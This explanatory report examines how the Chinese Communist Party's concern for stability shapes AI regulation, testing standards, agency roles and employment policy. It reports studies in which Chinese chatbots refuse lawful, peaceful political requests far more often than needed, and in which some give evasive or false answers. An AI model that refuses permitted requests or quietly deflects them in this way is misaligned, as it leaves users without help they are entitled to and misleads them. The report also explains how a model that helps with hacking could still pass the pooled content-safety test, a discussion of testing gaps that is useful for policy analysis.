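# How China's concern for social stability shapes its positions on AI safety cooperation

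## What stability means in Chinese politics and who makes AI policy

China has some of the world's earliest binding rules on artificial intelligence (AI), and since 2023 it has also taken part in international talks on the dangers of the most capable AI systems. Those talks concern AI safety cooperation: promises by developers to test their models, shared methods of testing, and agreements between governments on accidents and misuse. China sent a vice-minister to the first AI Safety Summit, in the United Kingdom in 2023, and in May 2026 it agreed with the United States to open a government dialogue on AI, as Matt Sheehan recounts in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*

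The Chinese Communist Party (CCP) directs China's domestic and foreign policy, and has long aimed to keep society stable and itself in power. That aim has clearly shaped Chinese rules for chatbots. Its influence on what China accepts or refuses in dealings with other countries is harder to establish, and depends partly on what the party means by stability and on who in the Chinese state writes AI policy.

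### Stability maintenance and national security

In United Nations documents, stability usually describes peaceful relations between states, or peaceful societies that protect individual rights. The CCP uses the word differently. Decoding China's *Stability*, David Bandurski's entry in a dictionary of Chinese official terms, ties it to managing splits inside the party and to the assumption that only the party can keep order. The party also uses the word to justify "stability maintenance" (*weiwen*), its coercive system for preventing and containing protest, unrest and organised opposition.

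Deng Xiaoping spoke of "stability and unity" as early as 1975, mainly to stop party factions from fighting and let the economy recover. The slogan "stability overrides everything" took shape in the late 1980s and was used everywhere after troops crushed the Tiananmen protests in June 1989. *The Rise of the Security State* (Wang and Minzner, 2015) traces China's system of stability maintenance to the 1989 protests and the collapse of communist governments in Eastern Europe. It finds that responding to protest became central to local government over the next two decades, and that officials used concessions as well as repression. The concessions matter for AI because officials who fear unrest may protect workers' jobs as readily as they censor workers' complaints.

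China Media Project's *Preserving Stability* (2012) records three peaks in the Chinese media's use of the phrase "preserving stability" between 1989 and 2012: the year after Tiananmen, the 1999 campaign against the Falun Gong religious movement, and 2009, the 60th anniversary of the People's Republic. The short form *weiwen* first appeared in the party newspaper *People's Daily* in 2002. By then rapid growth had brought inequality and unrest, and policing had expanded in response. Scholars criticised the result as "rigid stability" because heavy pressure often provoked the conflicts that officials wanted to prevent.

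Under Xi Jinping, who took power in 2012, stability maintenance has increasingly merged with national security. In April 2014 he introduced the "comprehensive national security concept", which extends security to the economy, culture, information and other areas, and puts "political security" first. *National Security after China's 20th Party Congress* (Greitens 2023) equates political security with regime security, meaning the protection of the socialist system, party leadership and Xi's position at the centre. Foreign affairs come second in this approach, which a scholar at a think tank affiliated with the Ministry of State Security sums up as "internal as main and external as auxiliary".

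The concept also strongly emphasizes prevention. Xi has long praised the "Fengqiao experience", a Mao-era practice of enlisting residents to report and settle disputes before they spread beyond the village. Party leaders now want "risk monitoring and early warning" nationwide. In May 2023 the Central National Security Commission, the party body that Xi chairs, called for better governance of data and AI. The priority is also written into law. Jerker Hellström points out in Decoding China's *Security* that the 2015 National Security Law lists threats to "the state's power to govern" first and commits the state to party leadership.

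The concept of stability covers so much of Chinese public policy that it can justify nearly any rule. A reference to it in an AI document is therefore weak evidence that regime security was the motive. In *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance*, Qiao-Franco and van Beek (2025) read many such references as officials' way of signaling alignment with Xi's philosophy in rules they wrote for more practical reasons.

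### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* covers both "safety" (no accidents) and "security" (no threats, including political ones). In a 2018 speech Xi said that China must ensure that AI is *anquan*, reliable and controllable. Qiao-Franco and van Beek translate the word there as "safe". Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, prints "safe [or secure]". With "safe", the sentence reads like an engineer's demand that the system should not malfunction. With "secure", it is also a demand that nobody, whether a foreign government or a domestic opponent, should be able to turn the system against the state. A Chinese listener does not have to choose. ("Controllable" has a range of meanings of its own.)

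Translators have disagreed over how to translate a whole document for the same reason. A 2025 Chinese national standard sets requirements for generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. The standard's own English title begins "Basic security requirements". The translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), uses "safety" instead, on the grounds that the text mainly concerns accidents and unforeseen problems rather than deliberate abuse. ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* keeps "security".

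CSET's reason is only partly convincing. The drafters say in their introduction that their main target is services that can shape public opinion or mobilise society, which the party considers a security problem. The distinction is even less clear in everyday usage, where, as Nyman observes, *anquan* can also mean "stable". Two governments can therefore endorse "AI safety" in a joint text and mean different things by it, including censorship, even if the translation is accurate.

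### Development and security

Chinese AI documents often use the phrase "attach equal importance to development and security". Its practical meaning has depended on which of the two had priority beforehand. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Sheehan gives a short history of the phrase that he calls a "cursory understanding". By his account, it arose around Xi's 2014 security concept. Earlier leaders had put growth first, so equal importance meant more attention to security. By the time the phrase appeared in the 2023 regulation on generative AI, security had dominated technology policy for about three years, and the phrase meant more room for development.

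Greitens supports the first half of this history with evidence from party texts. Xi told provincial officials in 2016 that "nothing is possible without security and stability", and by 2023 leaders regularly described security as the precondition for development. Oddly, security was becoming more prominent in general party language in the same year that AI policy began to emphasize it less.

The economy explains much of the difference. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a "crackdown era" from 2020 to late 2022, when growth had rebounded to 8.4 percent and leaders believed that Chinese AI had largely caught up with American AI. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 showed that it had not. Growth fell to about 3 percent that year, crowds protested against pandemic lockdowns, and youth unemployment reached 21.3 percent in June 2023. In April 2023, regulators published a draft rule requiring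 AI training data and outputs to be true and accurate, a standard that no chatbot could meet. Scholars objected in public, companies such as Baidu lobbied quietly, and the final version in July was much softer. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan titled her analysis "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security," a saying from party circles.

The saying is compatible with a concern for stability. If unemployment and stagnation cause unrest, faster AI development can itself be a form of stability maintenance, and fear of unrest can lead officials both to adopt a censorship rule and to relax it. The stability explanation therefore accounts for more policies, but it is also easier to fit to any outcome after the fact.

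The Carnegie Endowment goes further and proposes a cycle in which leaders tighten control when they feel technologically strong and loosen it when they feel behind. Four periods since 2017 are little evidence for a cycle, and the pattern gives no clear prediction for early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model near the global frontier and technological confidence rose while the economy stayed weak. Policy since then has pursued both development and security. In May 2026, three agencies issued joint opinions on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf), which the research firm Trivium China described as the "familiar dual-track playbook" of faster development and stronger security.

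### Who makes AI policy

Xi sets the direction but does not appear to write the rules. Sheehan contrasts AI with the zero-COVID policy, which Xi tied himself to directly; state media have not credited him with directing the AI regulations, and many of their provisions originated with academics and think tanks. Qiao-Franco and van Beek reach the same conclusion. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues broad plans, such as the 2017 AI development plan and the 2025 "AI+" plan to spread AI through the economy. Ministries and agencies compete with one another as they turn general aims into rules.

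The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, is the most important of them for binding rules. It also serves as the office of a party commission under Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, which gives it close access to the top leadership. Its first concern with AI was "content security", its term for controlling politically unwelcome material. Sheehan reports that over roughly the past two years it has widened its scope to include AI-enabled cyberattacks, psychological harm and the risks of AI agents.

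TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, does much of the technical work under the CAC's guidance. Its AI Safety Governance Framework catalogues risks and countermeasures, and since 2025 has given significant space to extreme dangers such as loss of human control. TC260 also draws on organisations outside the censorship system. Universities and companies such as Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft the 2025 standard on generative AI, along with a police research institute.

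The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planner, wants growth and investment, and has to worry about employment as well. Part of its role in AI is on the record:

- The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, the 2023 regulation, carry the NDRC's name second among seven issuing bodies. Signature order is one measure of bureaucratic influence in China.
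- The NDRC leads the implementation of the AI+ plan.
- It has a visible part in foreign policy on AI. LexisNexis China's *Action Plan for AI Cooperation and Development Released* gives the NDRC's website as the source of a July 2026 plan that covers rules, standards and safety governance.

The rest comes from conversations. Sheehan says that after ChatGPT's release, top leaders had the NDRC coordinate AI policy across ministries because they no longer wanted to leave the field mainly to a content regulator. Nobody has announced this. He has heard that an NDRC vice-chair runs an interagency group, but cannot confirm it. He has also heard that Vice Premier He Lifeng, who once headed the NDRC, became worried about AI and jobs and commissioned a study, but Sheehan places this "firmly in the realm of rumor." The change in signatures is consistent with the NDRC coordinating policy, but does not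 show how much power it has in that role.

Other ministries have narrower interests. The industry ministry (MIIT) promotes commercial use and co-signs many CAC rules. It generally prefers lighter regulation, as does the science ministry, which led AI policy in the years after 2017. The labour ministry came to AI policy late and wants to keep people in work. In January 2026 it promised policy documents on AI's effects on employment. The foreign ministry handles global AI diplomacy and coordinates its own AI work through its arms control department. It represents China's interests in helping to write international rules and escaping restrictions on advanced chips, two goals that Qiao-Franco and van Beek put near the centre of the country's foreign AI policy.

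This division of labour complicates cooperation. Sheehan notes that the Chinese officials best able to work with foreigners often lack real power at home, and that more powerful officials often have little experience of engaging with foreigners or little wish to do so. The CAC is the obvious partner for discussing model testing, but it is a party-centred body that focuses mostly on domestic matters.

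The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) calls its emergence a pivotal moment for the governance of advanced AI in China. Diplomacy played a large part in its creation. According to Sheehan, foreign contacts told China in 2024 that it would need its own institute to be considered for a new international network of such bodies. Chinese agencies competed to own the project, and the government settled on an association of existing organisations, which made its debut around the Paris AI summit in February 2025. The association is not formally part of the government, though Sheehan and others heard that it sits under the NDRC. The Carnegie Endowment finds its claim of strong official support credible, but it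 is unclear whether it has any power beyond that of its members.

### Which documents bind

Foreign commentary often treats any Chinese AI document as "regulation". The documents differ greatly in force.

| Instrument | Usual issuer | Force | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | National People's Congress, the legislature | Binding | Cybersecurity Law (2017) |
| Departmental measures | CAC with other ministries | Binding, with penalties | Generative AI measures (2023) |
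| Mandatory national standard (prefix GB) | National standards authorities | Binding | Labelling of AI-generated content (2025) |
| Recommended national standard (prefix GB/T) | National standards authorities | Voluntary in form | Requirements for generative AI services (2025) |
| Guidelines and opinions | Ministries or expert committees | Political or technical guidance | Opinions on AI agents (2026) |
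| Framework | TC260 | Non-binding | AI Safety Governance Framework |

The State Council can also issue binding administrative regulations without the legislature's approval. China still has no comprehensive AI law. The legislature put AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, no official draft has appeared. A statute now includes a provision on AI governance, but it sets no detailed obligations for companies.

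Some standards carry more weight than their formal rank suggests. The 2023 measures require certain services to undergo a security assessment, and in early 2024 TC260 published a technical document setting out what the assessment should cover, according to SESEC, a European project on Chinese standards. That document became the basis for a recommended national standard that took effect in November 2025. The standard supports model filing, the procedure by which the CAC assesses and registers a public-facing service before launch, so companies that need to file have good reason to follow it even though it is formally voluntary. How strictly officials enforce it is less certain. CSET doubts that the more demanding provisions will hold up against fierce competition and rapid releases.

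Weak rules can also become stricter. The duty to label AI-generated content began in 2021 as a loosely enforced clause in a regulation on recommendation algorithms, and reached its full, detailed form in 2025 after several rounds of rules and standards. Sheehan regards this as a common path for Chinese technology policy. So TC260's framework, which warns about loss of control, is voluntary now but may be an early version of binding rules.

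### Models and tests

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An open-weight model is one whose developer releases its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. The developer cannot recall the model once copies have spread. Several leading Chinese models are open-weight, including DeepSeek's and Alibaba's Qwen. The Carnegie Endowment points out that these models appeal domestically because a province can build its own applications on them at a fraction of the cost of training a model from scratch.

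The term "AI safety", like the Chinese *anquan*, covers two kinds of test. A content-safety test checks whether a model refuses or avoids prohibited answers, including politically prohibited ones. The 2025 Chinese standard, for example, requires that at least 90 percent of sampled outputs be free of 31 listed risks. A dangerous-capability evaluation checks whether a model could give serious help with cyberattacks or weapons, or could evade human control. The results can differ. A model that declines every question about Tiananmen may still write effective malicious code, and a model may discuss Tiananmen freely but be too weak to help an attacker.

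### Domestic aims and foreign positions

Specialists disagree about how much the concern for stability shapes Chinese AI policy. Sheehan's 2023 study ranks information control, and the political and social stability that results from it, first among the motives for China's regulations. He considers global leadership in AI governance a "nice-to-have". His best evidence is that regulators began with recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, which mattered to the party's control of public opinion but which a government trying to impress the rest of the world would not have chosen to regulate first. Qiao-Franco and van Beek hold that technical, economic and social problems drive AI policy more than ideology does.

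The early rules support Sheehan's view, but they cover online content, where one would expect political control to matter most. Promises about frontier models, methods for testing them and agreements with Washington involve different ministries and a foreign rival. The early rules therefore leave open which of China's positions in these areas come from the party's domestic aims and which any government in China's place would hold.

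## Information control: how political rules became technical requirements

Information control is the party's effort to decide what people in China can read, say and use to organise. It brought the CAC into AI policy, and between 2021 and 2026 it shaped binding rules on recommendation feeds, deepfakes, chatbots, content labels and AI companions. The rules use political language that is too broad for engineers to implement, so TC260 turned much of it into lists of forbidden content, test questions and pass marks.

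In December 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Beijing was taking "extraordinary steps" to control AI, partly because chatbots might give answers that lead people to question party rule (quoted in Political Wire's *China Is Worried AI Threatens Party Rule*, 2025). The newspaper based this partly on the regulations themselves and on purges of online content, so its report is more an interpretation of the rules than separate evidence of their drafters' aims, and the history of each rule is a better guide to those aims.

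### The worry behind each rule

The 2021 regulation on recommendation algorithms, the software that picks what each user sees in a feed, goes back to a dispute in 2017. Sheehan traces the term "algorithmic recommendation" in state media to a party backlash that year against ByteDance, whose news apps let algorithms decide what people read. The party saw this as a threat to its power to set the public agenda. The final regulation requires platforms to "actively transmit positive energy" and to adjust lists of hot topics by hand to reflect government priorities.

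Journalists and academics had documented the dangerous schedules that algorithms set for food couriers, and regulators added protections for such workers while drafting the regulation. They also added limits on price discrimination. The Carnegie Endowment considers many of the provisions too vague to enforce, though platforms added a switch for turning recommendations off. The most lasting part of the regulation was the algorithm registry, under which developers whose algorithms could sway public opinion or mobilise people must report how they trained and deployed those algorithms and assess their security.

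Deepfakes worried the party at about the same time, because fabricated video can look authentic. The technology company Tencent promoted the milder term "deep synthesis", which became the name of the 2022 regulation. The regulation bans using such tools for fake news, requires users to register under their real names, and requires a conspicuous label on content that might mislead the public. Regulators finished it on 25 November, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

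ChatGPT prompted the 2023 measures on generative AI. The April draft required data and outputs to be true and accurate, but the final *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require only "effective measures" to increase accuracy. The law firm Han Kun (2023) noted that the final text also applies to fewer activities, covering services offered to the public in mainland China but not research or internal use. The International Bar Association found the final text more tolerant of immature services than the draft.

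The drafters gave companies much more room on accuracy and research than on politics. Article 4 of the final text requires services to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and prohibits content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines "national unity and social stability". It also covers discrimination, privacy, intellectual property and users' health.

Article 12 of the 2023 measures extended the deep-synthesis labelling requirement to images and video from generative services, a step towards the mandatory labelling standard of 2025. The party's worry about fabricated content partly explains the requirement. But any government would have reason to want labels because of fraud and impersonation, so labelling is weak evidence of a specifically political motive.

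The newest rules cover AI companions, which Jiang (2026), in *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*, describes as services that imitate human personality and provide sustained emotional interaction. The CAC, the NDRC and three other agencies published the rules on 10 April 2026, effective 15 July, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) names two sets of risks behind the rules: users' emotional dependence, and risks to cybersecurity and information security.

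The companion rules address political concerns as well as emotional dependence. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) lists national security and the public interest among the rules' aims. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* (2026) reports that the December 2025 draft banned content that endangers national security, along with obscenity and gambling. According to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, the draft also exempted products aimed at users abroad, which suggests that regulators were mainly concerned with effects inside China.

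### How a company launches a chatbot

Article 17 of the 2023 measures requires a security assessment and a filing from any service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". A general chatbot has both, so a company that wants to offer one to the public in mainland China must complete the assessment and the filing.

The details of the assessment come from TC260's February 2024 document, which CSET translated, and from the national standard that grew out of it, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), issued by the market regulator (SAMR) and the standards administration (SAC). Most of the numbers are the same in both documents.

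Both documents use the same list of 31 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", including subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography and false information. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven concern other people's rights, such as privacy and reputation. The last two, inaccurate and unhelpful content, apply to services with higher safety requirements, such as medical information services.

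The company samples each source of training data before collecting from it, and rejects the source if more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", meaning it contains any of the first 29 risks. After collection, it samples again and applies the same limit. It then filters all the data and checks the result. People examine at least 4,000 items, and 96 percent of them must be clean. Software examines at least 10 percent of the data, and 98 percent of that sample must be clean. A company that uses foreign data must combine it "reasonably" with domestic data, but neither document gives a ratio.

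The company must compile a list of at least 10,000 keywords for screening data and user inputs. The list must include at least 200 terms for each of the eight "core values" risks and 100 for each kind of discrimination, and be updated at least once a week.

The company writes a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks and updates it at least monthly. It tests the model on at least 1,000 of these questions, and at least 90 percent of the answers must contain none of the 31 risks.

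Two more question banks, of at least 500 questions each, test whether the model refuses the right questions. The company draws at least 300 questions from each bank. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse and at most 5 percent of those it should answer. The questions it should answer include some about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". A chatbot that refused every political question would therefore fail, so the company has to train it to discuss these subjects in an acceptable way.

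Under the 2024 document, the company or an outside assessor grades every provision as met, not met or not applicable. The company's legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and for legal compliance sign an in-house report, which goes to the regulator with the filing. A company that misses a requirement can explain the failure and describe a plan to fix it, which leaves regulators some discretion. The CAC also does its own checks. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) cites a Carnegie Endowment finding that CAC teams audited models with a strong focus on politically sensitive questions.

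The filing system has grown quickly. Pan and Xu count 238 services that completed filing in 2024. By November 2025, the total had reached 611 services and 306 apps, according to CEIAS, a Central European research institute.

After launch, the company monitors what users type, employs staff in proportion to the size of the service, and takes complaints. It repeats the safety assessment after important model updates. If it finds illegal content, Article 14 of the 2023 measures requires it to stop and remove the content, correct the model through further training, and report to the authorities. If it finds a user engaged in illegal activity, it must warn, restrict or suspend the user, keep records, and report that too.

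The CAC follows up with campaigns, including one against the misuse of AI from April to July 2025. In its public account, quoted by Pan and Xu, the CAC credits the developer BaiChuan with dropping questionable data sources and the security company 360 with blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content more accurately.

The 2025 standard changed the status and coverage of the requirements more than the thresholds.

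| Subject | February 2024 document | Standard in force since November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent of answers acceptable | Main text | Main text |
| Refusal rates of 95 and 5 percent | Main text | Appendix "for reference" |
| Training data pass rates of 96 and 98 percent | Main text | Appendix "for reference" |
| Manual check of training data | 4,000 items in total | 4,000 items for each format, such as text or video |
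| Question banks | No rule on languages | Must cover every language that the service supports |
| Suspending users | After three prohibited inputs in a row or five in a day | Company sets and announces its own limit |
| Building on another company's model | Only a model already filed | No such clause |
| Chips and software | Assess security of supply | No such clause |
| Hidden backdoors in the model | No specific check | Regular inspection |
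| Models that run on a user's device | No specific rules | Keyword filtering and safety logs on the device |
| Malware, biological and chemical weapons, AI that deceives or copies itself | General warning, no test | No mention |

The move to an appendix may matter less than it seems. A service that misses the refusal rates is still non-compliant under the appendix, which is the only place an assessor can find numerical thresholds. The 2024 document already only recommended sizes for the keyword list and question banks, though it required the pass rates.

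### What happens to the models

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five foreign models, in versions from 2023 and 2025, 145 questions about Chinese politics. They generally asked each question in 100 separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. No foreign model refused more than 2.8 percent of the time.

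Some answers were false, which is worse than a refusal because a refusal at least shows the user that something is missing. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. DeepSeek gave completely inaccurate answers about 22 percent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the foreign models.

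These differences could come from Chinese training data or weaker technology instead of regulation. Pan and Xu found that the gap between Chinese and foreign models shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, which should not happen if the Chinese models are simply less capable. Switching from Chinese to English changed each model's refusal rate by much less than the gap between the two groups, so Chinese-language data cannot explain the whole gap. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study released before the 2023 measures took effect, refused least. Pan and Xu caution that its academic origins may explain this, and that their study does not show that regulation caused the refusals.

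A later experiment by Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, shows more precisely what the models avoid. They wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, varying the location (China, a foreign democracy or an invented place), whether the user wanted to organise people or only express a view, and whether the activity supported or opposed the government.

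The four Chinese models refused 86 percent of English requests about China, 24 percent of those about a foreign democracy and 28.5 percent of those about an invented place. Kimi, a Chinese chatbot, wrote a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city. When the researchers changed only the place names to Chinese ones, Kimi refused and pointed the user to official channels.

The models also refused requests to organise people more often (60 percent) than requests to express an opinion (33 percent). Even when the activity supported the government, they refused 54 percent of requests to organise and 24 percent of requests to express an opinion. This closely matches the logic of stability maintenance, in which any crowd is a risk, whatever its cause. Earlier research on Chinese social media found that human censors had the same priority. They left much criticism of the government online but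 removed posts that could lead to collective action.

The chatbots are less selective than those censors. They refused 42 percent of requests that only criticised the government, although three of the four could identify such criticism as non-mobilising about 95 percent of the time. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers may make chatbots refuse too much because leaving prohibited content available is riskier for them. If so, the rules' limit on excessive refusals does little to offset their fear of punishment. The party may also lose information, since officials learn about local grievances from the criticism they tolerate.

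Some of the effect is not specific to Chinese developers, because American models also refused more often when a request concerned China, at 23 percent compared with none for the foreign democracy. When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models showed a much smaller gap in refusals between requests about China and requests about other places. However, 23 percent of their answers in Chinese avoided the request without openly refusing it, compared with 2 percent in English, and a test that counts only refusals would miss these answers.

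*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About (2025)* similarly found that models from Chinese companies refused more questions about Chinese political figures than about others. Some apparent refusals were only statements that the model had no information about the person.

### Whether the limits survive a download

Many Chinese models are open-weight, so users can download them and avoid any restrictions that are in the company's online service rather than in the model itself. Some restrictions are clearly in the service. When *Information Suppression in Large Language Models (2025)* tested DeepSeek's R1 model on 646 sensitive topics through the company's interface, some requests produced only the error message "Content Exists Risk".

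In February 2025, soon after R1's release, *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI (2025)* stated that censorship appeared absent when the model ran locally. Later work contradicts this, at least for related models. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models (2025)* examined a smaller downloadable model that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. It found that the model's forbidden topics included national leaders, the Communist Party and social stability, alongside ordinary safety topics such as phishing and contraband.

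The amount of censorship varies between models from the same company. *R1dacted (2025)* collected 10,030 prompts that R1 censors and put them to DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training. V3 gave slanted, formulaic answers to 12.9 percent and refused 0.5 percent. Because the prompts were selected from those R1 censors, these figures do not measure how often V3 censors in general, but they suggest that much of R1's censorship came from something the two models do not share.

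Liu and colleagues also found more refusals about China in the two open-weight models they tested, but one of those was American, and their experiments could not separate trained behaviour from service filters. The evidence suggests that some political limits are in the weights, but nobody has established what share. Developers abroad who build on Chinese models may pass these limits on without knowing it, though they can retrain the models to remove them.

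Training data can carry Chinese political influence into models even when their developers aren't Chinese. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports on research in which two American models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, gave answers closer to Beijing's positions in Chinese than in English, a difference the TC260 tests cannot have caused.

### Whether censorship capacity helps with safety

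Critics can argue that these rules protect the party and add little safety. The list of 31 risks supports this view because it has no category for cyberattacks or for biological and chemical weapons. The Carnegie Endowment finds that the rules of 2020 to 2022 focused on information flows rather than the safety and ethics questions then emerging in the West. The models' behaviour also supports this view, since helping someone organise a peaceful petition endangers nobody's physical safety.

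The opposing argument is that regulatory tools built for one purpose can later serve others. Sheehan describes the algorithm registry as scaffolding that makes each later rule easier to build, and notes that audits and technical standards can support either speech controls or democratic oversight. According to the Carnegie Endowment, CAC officials dealt with companies and learned which information was useful and which interventions were technically feasible. Regulators have already used these tools against harms other than dissent, in the protections for couriers and the companion rules.

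The regulatory burden has also been bearable. Sheehan (2026) notes in *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China* that Chinese AI companies took off after Beijing regulated AI. This does not show that regulation helped them, but it makes it harder to argue that any pre-launch test would cripple the industry.

One case can test both arguments. Suppose the company's chatbot handles every political question as the rules require, but gives a user effective help breaking into a power utility's network.

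The content-safety test would probably not stop a model that helps with hacking. The nearest category is "other content prohibited by laws and administrative regulations", which must make up at least 50 of the 2,000 test questions. Even if the company used all 50 to test for hacking and the model helped every time, it would lose only 2.5 percentage points and could still pass the 90 percent mark. The refusal test has the same weakness. Only 20 of the 500 questions that the model should refuse, or 4 percent, must come from that category, and the model can fail to refuse 5 percent and still pass.

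Adding more hacking questions would only partly help. A pooled pass rate makes sense for many small harms, such as insulting or inaccurate answers, but a single effective answer about an attack can do great damage. The test also checks only whether an answer contains prohibited content, while a dangerous-capability evaluation has to establish whether the help would work. Experience in grading political answers is little preparation for that.

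The procedures after launch are more useful in this case. Article 14 covers any illegal activity, so a company that discovers the attack must restrict the user, keep records and report to the authorities, as it would with political content. But the attack is harder to discover than a banned slogan, which a keyword filter may catch, because an attacker can divide the work into coding requests that look ordinary.

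These procedures do not cover an open-weight model once someone has downloaded it, because no service provider monitors its use. They also do not cover research and internal use, which the 2023 measures exclude, so a developer can run a highly capable model in-house without filing it. That exemption made sense for a rule about public opinion, since a model cannot sway the public if the public cannot use it. It makes less sense for cyberattacks or loss of control, which can happen without a public launch.

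The second argument is therefore right about institutions, since China has a checkpoint before launch, a reporting duty, and officials used to demanding changes from developers. It is wrong if it treats passing the current test as evidence of wider safety. To use these institutions against severe risks, regulators would need separate tests with their own pass marks, specialists to run them, and authority over models that companies have not released.

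The evidence is mixed on whether China is extending state control over AI releases to severe risks. TC260's 2024 document included a warning about malware and weapons, but the 2025 standard dropped it instead of turning it into a test. TC260's separate, non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework does cover such dangers. Tech Policy Press reports that China is now moving towards keeping its most capable models closed and limiting them to approved users, out of fear that the United States could use such models to attack Chinese networks. That would extend state control to a severe risk, though more to defend against a foreign rival than to control public opinion.

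## Employment: how fear of job losses entered AI policy

Employment became a concern in Chinese AI policy several years after censorship did. Until about 2024, officials expected AI to make China richer and seem to have assumed that displaced workers would find other work. By October 2026, the State Council was telling officials to assess the job losses that some AI projects might cause, and to be careful about introducing AI in industries that employ many people.

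### Why officials were calm

Sheehan attributes the earlier calm to what China's leaders had lived through. State-owned enterprises laid off 25 million workers between 1998 and 2001, but the economy kept growing. Output per person rose 25-fold between 1980 and 2020. A senior official of about 60 had seen repeated upheavals leave most people better off, and Sheehan guesses that officials expected the same of AI.

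Two small surveys suggest that this confidence has weakened. In early 2024 and early 2026, Sheehan asked roughly 12 people who advise Chinese regulators and companies to rank seven AI risks over the coming decade by how much each worried them. Job losses ranked sixth in 2024 and second in 2026, when they were almost level with misinformation and far ahead of the other five risks.

Sheehan calls the surveys "very unscientific". He did not choose the participants at random, they may not have said what they really think, and in a group of 12, a few people changing their minds can move a risk several places in the ranking. Still, a rise from sixth to second is large, and official documents changed in the same direction over those two years.

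### The Wuhan robotaxi dispute

In 2024 the technology company Baidu was expanding its driverless taxi service in the central Chinese city of Wuhan. In late June a local taxi company published a letter accusing technology firms of "snatching the rice bowls" of drivers, a common Chinese expression for taking away someone's livelihood. Most of the letter's complaints concerned ride-hailing apps, but its lines about robotaxis caused an argument online. A couple of weeks later a Baidu robotaxi hit a jaywalking pedestrian, who was not seriously hurt, and the dispute became a top trending topic on Chinese social media.

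That much is on the public record. Sheehan also heard that drivers had organised a kind of strike, repeatedly hailing robotaxis and cancelling at the last minute until the service could not function. He searched for evidence of this and found none. Censors may have removed it, though he thinks such a thorough removal would be unusual, or the strike may never have happened.

Several influential people in Chinese AI policy independently told Sheehan that events in Wuhan made officials take job losses seriously. He thinks this reaction was out of proportion to a brief online argument. That is partly why he gives the strike story some credence, since the party is especially sensitive to collective action. But the size of the reaction is poor evidence for a strike, because the party also watches online anger closely, and a trending topic about lost livelihoods might have been enough to alarm officials.

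The Wuhan dispute is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In employment guidelines issued in September 2024, the party's Central Committee and the State Council told officials to "proactively respond" to the effects of AI (Zhou 2024, *Steps taken for evolving job market*). A document of that rank probably takes longer to prepare than the two months or so between the dispute and the guidelines.

### Unemployment in 2026

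China's overall unemployment figures show no sign of an AI shock. Xinhua's *China's job market remains stable, urban unemployment rate continues to fall* (2026) puts the urban rate at 5.1 percent in October. The average for the first ten months was 5.2 percent, the same as a year earlier and below the government's target of about 5.5 percent.

Unemployment is much higher among young people. In October 2026, the rate was 17.2 percent for ages 16 to 24, 7.3 percent for ages 25 to 29 and 3.9 percent for ages 30 to 59, according to TMTPost's *国家统计局发布2026年10月份分年龄组失业率数据* (2026). The youth rate rises every summer as graduates start looking for work. It fell by 0.9 points to 18.0 percent in September, according to China News Service's *国家统计局公布9月份分年龄组失业率数据* (2026), which puts August at 18.9 percent. Cheng (2026), in *China's Youth Unemployment Hits Record High*, calls the August level a record, and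 it equals the figure for August 2025. The record applies only to the current series, which excludes students, whereas the 21.3 percent rate of June 2023 included them.

It is unclear how much of this unemployment AI has caused. A statistics official attributed the summer rise to the graduation season. Jing Daily's *Unemployment spikes for key Chinese age group as AI use spreads* links a record 7.7 percent unemployment rate among people aged 25 to 29 in spring 2026 to both automation and conflict in the Middle East. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Chinese technology giants had cut or restructured tens of thousands of jobs, partly because of AI. Companies have reason to hide the connection. The Manila Times' *China Inc deploys 'quiet' layoffs as Beijing promotes AI adoption* (2026) reports that Beijing wants them to adopt AI fast, but without visible job losses large enough to threaten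 social stability.

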